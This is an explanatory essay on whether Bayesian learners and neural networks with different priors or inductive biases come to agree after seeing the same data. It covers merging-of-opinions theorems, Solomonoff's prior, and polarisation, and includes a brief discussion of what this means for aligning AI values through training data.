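# Can shared experience make learners with different inductive biases agree?

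## What does it mean for two learners to agree?

In statistics and machine learning, a learner is anything that uses observations to form expectations about what it has not observed. Examples include a child picking up a language, a scientist fitting a curve to measurements, and a computer program that learns from text. Two learners can take in the same observations and still expect different things, because they start with different assumptions. Statisticians and philosophers have asked since at least the 1950s whether enough shared data removes such differences. Developers of AI systems now face a version of this question, since they try to give their systems good values largely by choosing what the systems learn from.

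### Why no learner can do without a bias

A hypothesis is a possible account of where the data comes from, and a learner's hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses it can consider. Suppose the data is the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. One hypothesis is that each number is double the last, which makes the next number 32. Another is that the nth number is the greatest number of regions a disc can be divided into by joining every pair of n points on its edge with straight lines. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give 31.

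Both rules fit all five numbers, so a learner that predicts 32 must get its preference for 32 from something other than the numbers. For any sixth number, there is a polynomial that fits the first five terms and gives that number next, so a learner with no preference among these rules could not make a prediction.

Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. "Bias" is a neutral term here. In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, Griffiths fits straight lines, quadratics and eighth-degree polynomials to noisy points from a quadratic function. With ten points, the eighth-degree polynomial fits the data most closely but predicts new points worse than the quadratic, because it fits the noise too. With a hundred points, the choice between those two hardly matters, but a learner that can only draw straight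 lines still can't match the curve.

### How data moves the odds

A Bayesian learner puts its bias into numbers. Before the data arrives it gives each hypothesis a probability, the prior, and afterwards a revised one, the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of another:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

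The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the first hypothesis makes the data than the second does.

For example, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum gave eight people a guessing game. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100. The player sees a few accepted numbers, picked at random, and judges which others the program would accept. Suppose the first example is 16. The range contains six powers of two, so the chance of drawing 16 is 1/6 if the rule is "powers of two". It contains fifty even numbers, so the chance is 1/50 if the rule is "even numbers". The Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an online version of Tenenbaum's model, uses these figures as its illustration. The likelihood ratio is 50/6, or about 8.3, in favour of "powers of two".

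Suppose two learners consider only these two rules. One starts with odds of 1 to 10 on "powers of two", the other with odds of 1 to 1,000. After seeing 16, the first learner's odds are 8.3 to 10, a probability of 45%. The next three examples (8, 2 and 64) each multiply the odds by another 8.3.

| Examples seen | Likelihood ratio so far | First learner's probability for "powers of two" | Second learner's probability |
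|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 8.3 | 45% | 0.8% |
| 4 | about 4,800 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 8 | about 23 million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The first learner's odds stay a hundred times the second's throughout, because the same ratio multiplies both. The learners agree in the end only because the odds have grown so large that a factor of a hundred no longer matters.

All this depends on the likelihood ratio differing from 1. If two hypotheses give every observation the same probability, each observation multiplies the odds by 1, so they never move from their prior value. For example, a learner that sees only the first thousand terms of a sequence will never shift its odds between "the sequence doubles forever" and "the sequence doubles for a million terms and then stops".

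The ratio also depends on how the learner thinks the examples were chosen. Tenenbaum considers a simpler learner that checks only whether a rule is consistent with the examples. "Powers of two" and "even numbers" fit 16, 8, 2 and 64 equally well for that learner, so the ratio is 1.

Sometimes the data favours a rule that nobody believes. "All powers of two, except 32 or 4" covers only 2, 8, 16 and 64, so it makes those four examples about five times as probable as "powers of two" does. Tenenbaum's players still overwhelmingly followed "powers of two". Their reluctance to use the narrower rule must come from the prior, and Tenenbaum's model leaves such rules out of its hypothesis space.

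### Four kinds of agreement

Two learners can agree about the next observation while disagreeing about the long run. For example, one may be certain that a coin lands heads with probability 0.50 on every toss, while the other is certain the probability is 0.51. Their predictions for the next toss differ by only 0.01. But the first is certain that the share of heads will settle at 50% over an endless run of tosses, and the second gives that outcome probability zero. Agreement on the whole future is a much stronger requirement, because the learners' probabilities must be close for every event, including events that depend on infinitely many observations. Mathematicians call the approach to this kind of agreement merging, and a theorem states when shared data must produce it.

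Learners can also agree on the hypothesis that explains the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes a convergence result in which false hypotheses very probably fall towards probability 0 as evidence accumulates, and a true one may rise towards 1. This result requires the rival hypotheses to make different predictions. If a sealed box displays "heads" half the time at random, one learner may think it contains a coin-tossing machine and another a random number generator. They can make identical forecasts for as long as the box runs and never agree on what is inside.

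The remaining kind of agreement concerns what to value and do. A farmer with dry fields and a roofer with an open roof may both put the chance of rain tomorrow at 90%, but the farmer wants rain and the roofer doesn't. In decision theory, a choice depends on the probabilities of the outcomes and how much the chooser wants each of them. Bayes' rule revises only the probabilities. Evidence can still change what people do, for example by showing that a plan will fail or by helping someone work out what they want, but people who agree on every forecast may still have different goals.

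### What a neural network brings to its data

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture determines how the weights turn an input into an output. Training usually starts from random weights, which an optimiser, generally some form of gradient descent, then changes in small steps to reduce the network's error on the training data. Nobody writes down a prior, but the architecture, the random starting weights and the optimiser together have much of the effect that a prior would have.

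*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested whether training produces each function about as often as Bayesian inference predicts. A function's prior probability is the chance that a network with random, untrained weights computes it. Its posterior probability is its share of the random networks that classify every training example correctly. The team trained at least ten thousand networks in a typical experiment, stopping each once it classified all its training examples correctly, and counted how often each function came up. The counts closely matched the estimated posterior across several architectures and datasets, including images and film reviews.

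On this account the architecture matters most, because it determines which functions are common among the random draws. *Neural Redshift* (2024) likewise reports that untrained networks already favour functions of a certain complexity, which depends on the architecture. The scale of the initial weights also matters. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), drawing these weights from a much wider range weakens the preference for simple functions but does not eliminate it. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) notes that the training method adds biases too, through the optimiser, the measure of error and any penalties on the weights.

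The comparison is only approximate. Mingard and colleagues tested yes-or-no classification, which is far from what a modern language model does, and even there they found smaller differences that depended on the optimiser and its settings. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think it "likely false for real-world neural networks" that training literally samples from the posterior. One known training method would do so in principle, but only after an unrealistically long run, and ordinary gradient descent departs from the posterior at fine scales. They find it more plausible that training ends up in a given broad region of good weights with a probability roughly proportional to that region's prior probability. "Draw and discard" is useful only as a definition, because nobody could carry it out for a language model. Scherlis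 and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing a close match to one small trained model, Pythia 31M, is one in a number with 360 million zeros.

A Bayesian learner also keeps all its hypotheses, each with its probability, whereas a training run ends with a single network. The Bayesian learner reaches the same posterior whatever the order of its observations, because the order in which it multiplies probabilities makes no difference. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee this, so what a network learns may depend on the order of its training data as well as the content.

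### Starting points that come from earlier data

What a learner starts with can differ from what its designers built into it, as language models show. Developers make these models in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns it into something that behaves like an assistant, as the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains. Developers show the model examples of good answers and also use comparisons in which people, or other AI systems, pick the better of two answers. Often they first train a separate reward model on the comparisons and use its scores to train the main model.

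Post-training thus begins with a network that pretraining has already shaped, so alignment "does not begin from a blank slate" (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026, *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*). In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter by pretraining models that had the same architecture and differed only in their training text about AI. They asked each model to choose between a well-behaved and a badly behaved action in thousands of scenarios. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained with about 1% extra synthetic documents about AI systems acting well. On scenarios for which the team had generated no documents, the figures were 40% and 6%. A gap between the two models remained after identical post-training.

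Three things need separate names. The architecture is the design of the learning system. The starting point is everything the learner brings to the data: its prior, architecture, initial weights, learning rule and any built-in rewards. The curriculum is what the learner sees, and in what order. Whether something belongs to the curriculum or the starting point depends on the stage of training. Web text is the curriculum in pretraining, but what the model learned from it is part of the starting point for post-training. Griffiths makes a similar point about people, arguing that a prior reflects everything that makes a hypothesis plausible to a learner, including experience in other domains, and is not a list of innate constraints.

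Even an architecture can carry traces of data. Activation functions are the simple curves that a language model applies to signals passing through it. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced a standard model's activation functions with curves tuned on one dataset, then froze those curves and trained new models from scratch on other datasets. Only 128 numbers passed from the old models to the new. Even so, curves tuned on mathematics questions made the new models worse than standard ones at language and code, while curves tuned on ordinary English text generally made them better.

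### Built in or taught?

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defines AI alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system "is trying to do what a human wants it to do". Which human's wants should count, and which of those wants, is a separate question about norms. Because the definition concerns what a system tries to do, it falls under the last of the four kinds of agreement, the one that does not appear in Bayes' rule.

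In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed building a program that simulates a child's mind and giving it "an appropriate course of education". He hoped that the child's brain would resemble a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that most of the work would lie in the teaching. Developers today take a similar approach. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues observe that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, but they warn that two networks can do equally well on that data and still generalise differently, which is the same problem as 31 and 32 on a larger scale.

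Whether alignment can be taught or must be partly built in depends on whether enough of the right data brings every reasonable learner to the same values. If it does, a developer can be careless about the starting point and focus on the curriculum. If some differences remain after any amount of data, the developer has to get part of the starting point right before the teaching begins.

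## When must learners who see the same data come to predict alike?

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the predictions of two Bayesian learners who see the same data will almost certainly merge, provided the learners agree at the start about which events are possible. Parmigiani's *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (2012) describes this condition more loosely, as the learners being rational and "not too opinionated".

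### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Two learners, P and Q, watch the same endless sequence of coin flips. Each starts with a prior that gives a probability to every event the sequence might contain, such as heads on the tenth flip or the share of heads settling at 50%. After n flips, each has updated its probabilities for the flips still to come. The total variation distance between the two learners after n flips, dₙ, is the largest difference between their updated probabilities for any one event.

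Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if Q gives probability zero to every event to which P gives probability zero. In other words, P hasn't ruled out anything that Q thinks could happen. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, states the theorem in this form:

If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability one.

"With Q-probability one" means that Q is certain of this before seeing any data.

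Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) point out in *Merging and Testing Opinions* that Q can be either a second learner or the process that produces the data. The theorem is about consensus in the first case and accuracy in the second, where a learner whose prior rules out nothing that can happen will eventually predict almost as well as someone who knew the process all along. They also show that the theorem's condition is close to necessary. If P gives every finite run of data positive probability and merges with Q, then Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P.

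### Why the learners merge

The proof follows a single number, the likelihood ratio between the two learners:

Zₙ = Q's probability for the first n observations ÷ P's probability for them

The ratio starts at 1. It rises whenever Q assigned the latest observation a higher probability than P did, and falls whenever Q assigned it a lower one.

P expects this ratio to stay the same, on average, after the next flip. Suppose P gives heads a probability of 0.5 and Q gives it 0.8. Heads would multiply the ratio by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and tails would multiply it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. P thinks both results equally likely, so P expects an average multiplier of 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1. The average is also 1 for any other pair of probabilities. From P's point of view, the ratio is therefore a martingale, which is a process whose expected next value always equals its present value.

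A martingale that can't fall below zero converges to a finite limit with probability one. If it kept swinging between 1 and 2 forever, a gambler could repeatedly buy at 1 and sell at 2 and expect unlimited profit, which is impossible in a fair game. The ratio therefore converges to a finite limit, Z∞, with probability one under P. The same is true under Q, because absolute continuity means that Q gives probability zero to any event that has probability zero under P.

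Under Q, the limit Z∞ is also above zero with probability 1. Under absolute continuity, Q's probability for any event equals the average of Z∞ under P, with Z∞ counted as zero for sequences outside the event. For the event that Z∞ is zero, this average is zero, so the event has probability zero under Q.

The last step connects the ratio to the disagreement:

dₙ = P's expected value of |Z∞ − Zₙ|, given the data so far ÷ 2Zₙ

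The numerator is the expected size, under P, of the ratio's remaining change, and it shrinks to zero as the ratio settles. Rare but enormous values of the ratio could prevent this, so the proof first establishes it for a capped ratio and then raises the cap. The denominator approaches a positive number, so dₙ goes to zero. Intuitively, if the learners still disagreed about future observations, those observations would keep changing the ratio, so the learners nearly agree once it settles.

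However, the disagreement need not fall at every step. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible outcomes. P gives each of them 20%. Q rules out outcome 1, gives 20% each to outcomes 2, 3 and 4, and gives 40% to outcome 5. The distance between them is 0.2. Now both learn whether the outcome is in the group {1, 2} or the group {3, 4, 5}. If it is in {1, 2}, Q becomes certain of 2 while P still thinks 1 equally likely, and the distance rises to 0.5. Averaging over both groups, Q expects a distance of 0.23 after this observation and P expects 0.30. Both therefore expect the observation to increase their disagreement, although the next one reveals the outcome and ends it.

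### Agreement in both learners' eyes

By the theorem, Q is certain of merging, but P may not be. Suppose a coin has an unknown probability of landing heads. Q thinks this probability is between 0 and 1/2, with all values equally likely, while P thinks it could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Everything Q considers possible is also possible for P, so Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P and expects to merge.

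P, however, starts with a 50% probability that the bias is above 1/2. If it is, Q can never learn this, because Q starts by giving it zero probability and no number of heads can raise that. The distance between the learners equals P's current probability that the bias is above 1/2. QuantEcon simulated 40 coins with biases drawn from P's prior and flipped each 3,000 times. The distance ended within 0.004 of 0 for every coin with a bias below 1/2, and within 0.004 of 1 for every other coin.

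For both learners to be certain of agreement, each must be absolutely continuous with respect to the other. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe this condition as agreement "on what events are possible". The learners may give an event very different probabilities, as long as neither gives it zero when the other doesn't.

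### Two learners and one coin

QuantEcon's main example has two learners who satisfy this condition but start far apart. Each has a Beta prior over the coin's bias. A learner with the prior Beta(a, b) predicts as if it had already seen a heads and b tails. After k heads in n real flips, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

The sceptic starts with a Beta(1, 8) prior and gives heads a probability of 1/9 (0.11), while the optimist starts with Beta(8, 1) and gives heads a probability of 8/9 (0.89). Both priors have positive density at every bias between 0 and 1, so each learner's distribution over sequences of flips is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's.

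After n flips with k heads, the sceptic's probability of heads on the next flip is (1 + k)/(n + 9) and the optimist's is (8 + k)/(n + 9). The gap between them is 7/(n + 9), however the flips land. In one simulated run, with a coin of bias 0.65, the gap fell from 0.78 to 0.011 over 600 flips. The distance between their predictions for the whole future fell much less, from 0.99 to 0.23.

The whole future takes longer because it includes events that depend on the exact bias, such as the share of heads settling below 64%. In this example dₙ equals the distance between the learners' posteriors for the bias. Each posterior is a hump near the observed share of heads. After 600 flips the centres of the humps are 0.011 apart, and each hump has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so they are still visibly offset. More flips bring the centres together in proportion to 1/n, but they also make the humps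 narrower, in proportion to 1/√n. Relative to their width, the humps approach each other only at the rate 1/√n. QuantEcon's exact averages for a coin of bias 0.65 follow that pattern:

| Flips seen | Gap for the next flip | Average distance over the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.519 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.255 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.183 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.058 |

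The gap for the next flip reaches 0.01 after 691 flips. At the rate in the table, the whole-future distance needs about 340,000.

Agreement takes longer for some coins than for others. QuantEcon also drew 80 biases from the sceptic's prior. The whole-future distance was below 0.30 in only 14% of the runs after 500 flips, and in 68% after 2,000. The slowest runs had biases below 0.004, where the optimist's prior puts so little probability that it takes a great many tails to move the optimist there.

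The likelihood ratio in this example never returns to 1. For a coin of bias 0.65 it settles at (0.35/0.65)⁷, or about 1/76, which means the optimist's prior continues to give the data about 76 times as much probability as the other prior does. The learners' predictions still merge, because new flips no longer change the ratio.

### A coin that the theorem doesn't cover

Both learners spread their probability over a continuous range of biases, so each gives a bias of exactly 0.65 a probability of zero. They therefore also give zero probability to the share of heads settling at exactly 0.65, which is certain to happen with such a coin. Because the theorem allows exceptions of probability zero, it guarantees merging for almost every bias that the learners' priors could produce, but not for any particular bias named in advance, such as 0.65.

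The sceptic and the optimist do merge with each other on this coin, as the simulation suggests, but proving it requires a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Neither ever merges with the truth, because someone who knows the bias gives probability 1 to the share of heads settling at exactly 0.65, while both learners give it probability 0 however many flips they see. Their distance from the truth, measured over all future flips, so stays at 1. Their forecasts for the next flip still approach 0.65, which is all most forecasters would want.

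### Agreeing about the near future

*Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1992) extends Blackwell and Dubins's work to several kinds of merging. Under weak merging, two learners' probabilities become close for any fixed number of observations ahead, but need not become close for the whole future. Weak merging holds if their probabilities for the next observation become close, because a forecast for ten coin flips combines ten successive forecasts for one flip.

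Suppose one learner is certain that a coin is fair, while another starts with a uniform prior, which treats all biases as equally likely. After k heads in n flips, the uniform learner gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip, by Laplace's rule. This approaches 1/2 if the coin is fair. After 50 heads in 100 flips, both learners give heads a probability of exactly 1/2 on the next flip, but they still differ about longer runs. The certain learner gives ten heads in a row a chance of 1 in 1,024, while the uniform learner gives it about 1 in 680 because it still allows for a bias towards heads. More flips of a fair coin shrink this gap too. However, the certain learner gives probability 1 to the long-run share of heads being exactly 1/2, while the uniform learner gives it 0, and no finite number of flips changes either figure.

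After 100 flips with 50 heads, the uniform learner's probability for the data is about 1/8 of the certain learner's, and after 10,000 flips with 5,000 heads it is about 1/80. This likelihood ratio keeps falling towards zero, so the learners can't merge fully. But the factor by which each flip multiplies it approaches 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives this as a sufficient condition for weak merging.

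If the coin's bias is 0.7 instead, the uniform learner's forecast approaches 0.7 while the certain learner's stays at 0.5, so the two don't come to agree. Leike shows that the uniform learner merges weakly with the truth for every fixed bias. No prior merges fully with the truth for every possible bias, because a prior can give positive probability to at most countably many exact biases, and there are uncountably many.

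The whole-future distance between two learners can stay large even as their disagreement about the next observation fades. QuantEcon considers two forecasters of a series of noisy measurements who never learn from the data. If their forecasts for the mth measurement differ by 2/m standard deviations, their whole-future distance falls to 0.08 after 100 measurements and keeps shrinking toward zero. If they differ by 2/√m, their distance for the next measurement alone is also about 0.08 after 100 measurements and goes to zero. But the remaining small differences add up to enough evidence to tell the two sets of forecasts apart with certainty, so the whole-future distance stays at 1.

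A still looser standard is almost weak merging, a term from Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging*. It requires the learners' near-term forecasts to be close except at a share of times that shrinks to zero. In one example in Leike's thesis, every observation is a 1. The learner predicts this with certainty except at moments that grow further and further apart, when it gives 1 a probability of only 1/2. These lapses never stop, but their share of all times shrinks to zero.

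Making equally good guesses requires less than any of these. Leike describes a coin that lands heads a third of the time and a learner who is certain that it does so a quarter of the time. The learner always guesses tails, and so would someone who knew the truth. The two therefore make the same mistakes, even though their probabilities never get closer. Leike argues that an artificial agent needs merging because it needs accurate beliefs about the results of its actions.

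Much of this work came from game theory. Kalai and Lehrer asked when players in an endlessly repeated game would learn to predict one another and so approach a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. According to Noguchi (2015), weak merging is enough for this, and the literature has since concentrated on it.

### A fixed allowance of error

The theorems so far concern the limit. A stronger condition also limits the total error along the way. Suppose a learner's prior is a mixture: a list of hypotheses, each with a positive weight, and one of them is true. Let P be the mixture, Q the true hypothesis and w its weight. The mixture's probability for any data is a sum that includes the true hypothesis's contribution, so

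P's probability for the data ≥ w × Q's probability for the data

This property is called dominance. It keeps the likelihood ratio Q/P at or below 1/w however long the sequence runs.

The bound on error uses relative entropy, which is the average, over what the truth produces, of the logarithm of the truth's probability divided by the learner's. For example, if a coin has a bias of 0.65 and the optimist gives heads 0.89, the relative entropy for that flip is 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.89) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.11), or about 0.2. A perfect forecast scores zero. The expected errors on successive observations add up to the relative entropy for the whole run of data. Since the ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds 1/w, neither does its average, and so

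total expected error ≤ ln(1/w)

This bound does not depend on the length of the sequence, so the total expected error of a learner with a mixture prior never exceeds a fixed amount.

If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of w = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the allowance is 20 × ln 2, or 13.9. By Pinsker's inequality, one of the standard relations between such distances listed in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025), the square of the gap between two forecast probabilities is at most half the forecasts' relative entropy. The squared gaps therefore add up to at most 6.93 on average. Even if the learner predicts forever, on average its next-step forecast will be off by 0.1 or more at most 693 times, and by 0.5 or more fewer than 28 times. If the true hypothesis had started with a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰, about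 one in a trillion, these limits would only double.

The argument is even simpler when the true sequence is deterministic. Suppose the learner always guesses the symbol to which it assigns the highest probability. Whenever it guesses wrong, it assigned the correct symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so its probability for the data so far falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability never drops below 2⁻²⁰, so the learner can make at most 20 wrong guesses.

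The uniform learner from the coin example has no such allowance, because it gives zero weight to every exact bias. Its total expected error can grow without limit, but it grows slowly and stays below ln(n + 1) after n flips. For a million flips, this bound is 13.8, about the same as the permanent allowance for a weight of 2⁻²⁰.

These results hold on average or with probability one, but leave open which sequences are exceptions. Huttegger and colleagues answer this for learners whose probabilities a computer can calculate. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a learner if no algorithmic test can single it out as untypical of what that learner expects. They proved that the random sequences are exactly those on which the total next-step error stays finite against every computable rival whose expected total error is bounded. Zaffora Blando argues in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic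 Randomness* that, because random sequences obey statistical laws, learners who agree on which sequences are random can be said to agree about what regularities to expect in nature.

### Solomonoff's prior

A mixture helps only if its list of hypotheses includes the true one. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a list that includes every hypothesis a computer could work out. The weights come from running random bits as a program on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The prior probability of some data is the chance that the machine's output begins with that data. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so hypotheses with short programs get most of the weight, and every computable hypothesis gets some.

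If a 20-bit program generates the sequence, its weight is at least 2⁻²⁰ and the learner makes at most 20 wrong guesses, or at most 1,000 for a 1,000-bit program. Leike shows that Solomonoff's prior also merges fully, over the whole future, with every computable process, including random ones. If a coin's bias is a number that no program can calculate, the prior merges only in the "almost weak" sense, which it can do because there are computable biases close to the true one.

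The prior still depends on a choice, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, called the reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translation program, so switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for a hypothesis by at most a fixed number of bits. That number can be large. If a hypothesis takes 20 bits on one machine and 10,020 on another, a learner using the first machine is allowed 20 wrong guesses and a learner using the second is allowed 10,020. Leike concludes that every guarantee for a finite time depends on the machine, although even a terrible choice of machine succeeds in the long run. Both learners merge with the truth and therefore with each other, but their choice of machine can determine how many mistakes they make first.

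The limit on total mistakes also doesn't determine when they will occur. On a computable sequence, the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives to the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. If a short program generates the sequence, the learner makes few wrong guesses in total, but nobody can calculate how many symbols it must see before its confidence in the correct next symbol stays above a given level.

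No real learner can use this prior exactly, because no program can compute it. Leike treats it as an ideal and compares it with more practical priors. One is the speed prior, which also penalises programs for long running times. It is computable but has a weaker guarantee, which is that it merges almost weakly with processes whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in reasonable (polynomial) time.

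### When the evidence itself is uncertain

All these learners treat their observations as certain, but real evidence is often less clear. For example, a cloth seen by candlelight may look green but might be blue. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. Under his rule, an experience changes the probabilities of "green" and "blue" without making either certain, and the learner adjusts its other beliefs to match.

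In *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, Huttegger (2015) showed that whether learners who update this way still merge depends on what the experience fixes. A "hard" shift fixes the new probability itself, say 70% for green, whatever the learner believed before. Huttegger extended the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to evidence of this kind. A "soft" shift fixes only how far the learner's odds move, so learners who started with different probabilities end up with different probabilities. Merging does not hold in general for soft shifts, and Huttegger concludes that rational learners can be expected to go on disagreeing in many such situations.

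The theorem also assumes countable additivity, meaning that for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice do not require this. Without it, two accounts of the world can give every finite run of data the same probability and still differ about events that depend on infinitely many observations. A learner who gives some weight to both accounts will never see data that favours one over the other. Pomatto and colleagues use this to show that learners can satisfy Savage's axioms, start with compatible beliefs and still disagree forever.

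### Speed and values

Absolute continuity guarantees eventual agreement, but how long it takes depends on the learners' starting beliefs and has no general limit. Suppose a coin has a bias of 0.51 and a learner considers only two hypotheses, 0.51 and 0.50, with starting odds of a million to one against 0.51. Each flip adds only about 0.0002, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in favor of 0.51, so the learner needs around 69,000 flips to reach even odds. With starting odds of 10³⁰⁰ to one against, it needs about 3.5 million. The theorem applies to both cases, since neither learner gives the truth a probability of zero.

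The theorems also don't imply that learners' values will converge, since they concern only the probabilities that Bayes' rule revises. Every figure in the coin example would be the same if the sceptic had bet on heads and the optimist on tails.

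## What if the learners disagree about what is possible?

Suppose two learners watch flips of a coin whose true bias is 0.7. The low learner is certain that the bias is at most 0.5 and thinks all values from 0 to 0.5 equally likely. The high learner is certain that it is above 0.5 and thinks all values from there to 1 equally likely. Neither prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply. The learners' forecasts for the next flip never meet:

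| Flips seen | Heads | Low learner's probability of heads | High learner's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.489 | 0.696 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.499 | 0.700 |

Both of them learn. The low learner's posterior concentrates just below 0.5, because the biases it allows that are nearest 0.7 fit the flips best. Each flip multiplies its odds for 0.5 against 0.4 by about 1.11 on average. But its forecast can't exceed 0.5, so the gap between the two learners' forecasts stays at about 0.2 forever. The distance between their forecasts for the whole future is 1 from the start, since the high learner is certain that the share of heads will settle above 0.5 and the low learner is certain that it won't.

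The flips contain evidence about which learner is right. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the high learner's prior gives the data about 36,000 times as much probability as the low learner's does, so an onlooker who started with even odds would strongly favor the high learner. The low learner can't come to favor the high learner, because it started with zero odds on the high learner being right. No finite run of flips flatly contradicts the low learner's prior either, because that prior gives every such run some positive probability.

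Two priors are mutually singular if some event has probability 1 under one and probability 0 under the other. Zaffora Blando stresses that learners can agree completely about which finite runs of data are possible and still have mutually singular priors. For example, one learner might be certain that a coin is fair, and another certain that it has a bias of 1/3.

### Turning disagreement into a bet

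Miller and Sanchirico (1996) use bets to show that a lasting disagreement about forecasts always involves a disagreement about what is possible. For example, suppose one learner is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 0.5, and another is certain that the probability is 0.7. On every flip, the first pays the second $4 for heads and receives $6 for tails. The first expects to gain 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = $1 per flip, and the second expects to gain 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = $1 per flip. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of winning an average of $1 per flip in the long run. One learner's gain is the other's loss, so each is certain of something that the other thinks impossible.

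Miller and Sanchirico construct such bets for any two learners whose forecasts keep differing by at least some fixed amount, and settle each bet before placing the next. They see no independent way to tell whether people satisfy absolute continuity, so they conclude that it "becomes the economic and behavioral equivalent of convergence".

### No middle ground for independent observations

Both bettors treat the flips as independent, so they learn nothing about later flips from past ones. Suppose two such learners agree about which outcomes are possible for each single observation. In 1948 the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani proved that their priors are then either equivalent, meaning that each is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, or mutually singular, meaning that they are not compatible at all.

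A calculation decides between the two. If the learners give heads on a certain flip the probabilities p and q, their overlap on that flip is

√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))

The overlap is 1 if p and q are equal and less than 1 otherwise. The priors are equivalent if the product of the overlaps over all flips is positive, and singular if it is zero. For biases of 0.5 and 0.7, the overlap is 0.979 per flip, so the product is 0.12 after 100 flips and less than one in a billion after 1,000.

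Any fixed difference in bias, however small, leads to the same result. The learners' forecasts are equivalent only if they approach each other fast enough that the squared differences have a finite sum (as long as the forecasts stay away from 0 and 1). A similar rule explains QuantEcon's two pairs of forecasters. Differences of 2/m have squares of 4/m², which have a finite sum, so those forecasters merge. Differences of 2/√m have squares of 4/m, whose sum grows without limit, so those forecasters don't merge.

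*Equivalence-Singularity Dichotomies from Zero-One Laws* (LePage and Mandrekar, 1972) derives Kakutani's result from the fact that, when observations are independent, any event that no finite number of them can affect has probability 0 or 1. Changing a few flips multiplies the likelihood ratio between the learners by some positive number, which can't turn a positive limit into zero or the reverse. So the probability that the ratio falls to zero is either 0 or 1.

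### Consensus or polarisation

Learners who do learn from the past can be partly compatible. Suppose a believer is certain that a coin is fair. A doubter is 80% sure that it is fair, and otherwise thinks that all biases between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The believer's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the doubter's, so the believer is certain that their opinions will merge, while the doubter is only 80% sure.

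Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove a general law about such cases. Any prior P can be split with respect to another prior Q:

P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ

Here Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, Pˢ and Q are mutually singular, and δ is a number from 0 to 1 (0.8 for the doubter). According to the law, P gives probability δ to merging with Q and probability 1 − δ to polarisation, in which the total variation distance between P and Q rises to 1. P gives no probability to any other outcome, such as a distance that settles at 0.6 or oscillates forever.

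The law has three conditions. The learners must share their evidence, which requires Q to give positive probability to any finite data whenever P does. The evidence must accumulate without loss, and it must eventually settle every event the learners have opinions about.

The distance between the doubter and the believer equals the doubter's probability that the coin isn't fair. It starts at 0.2, and 100 flips can move it either way:

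| Heads in 100 flips | Doubter's probability that the coin is fair | Distance from the believer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 0.03 |
| 60 | 81% | 0.19 |
| 70 | 0.9% | 0.99 |

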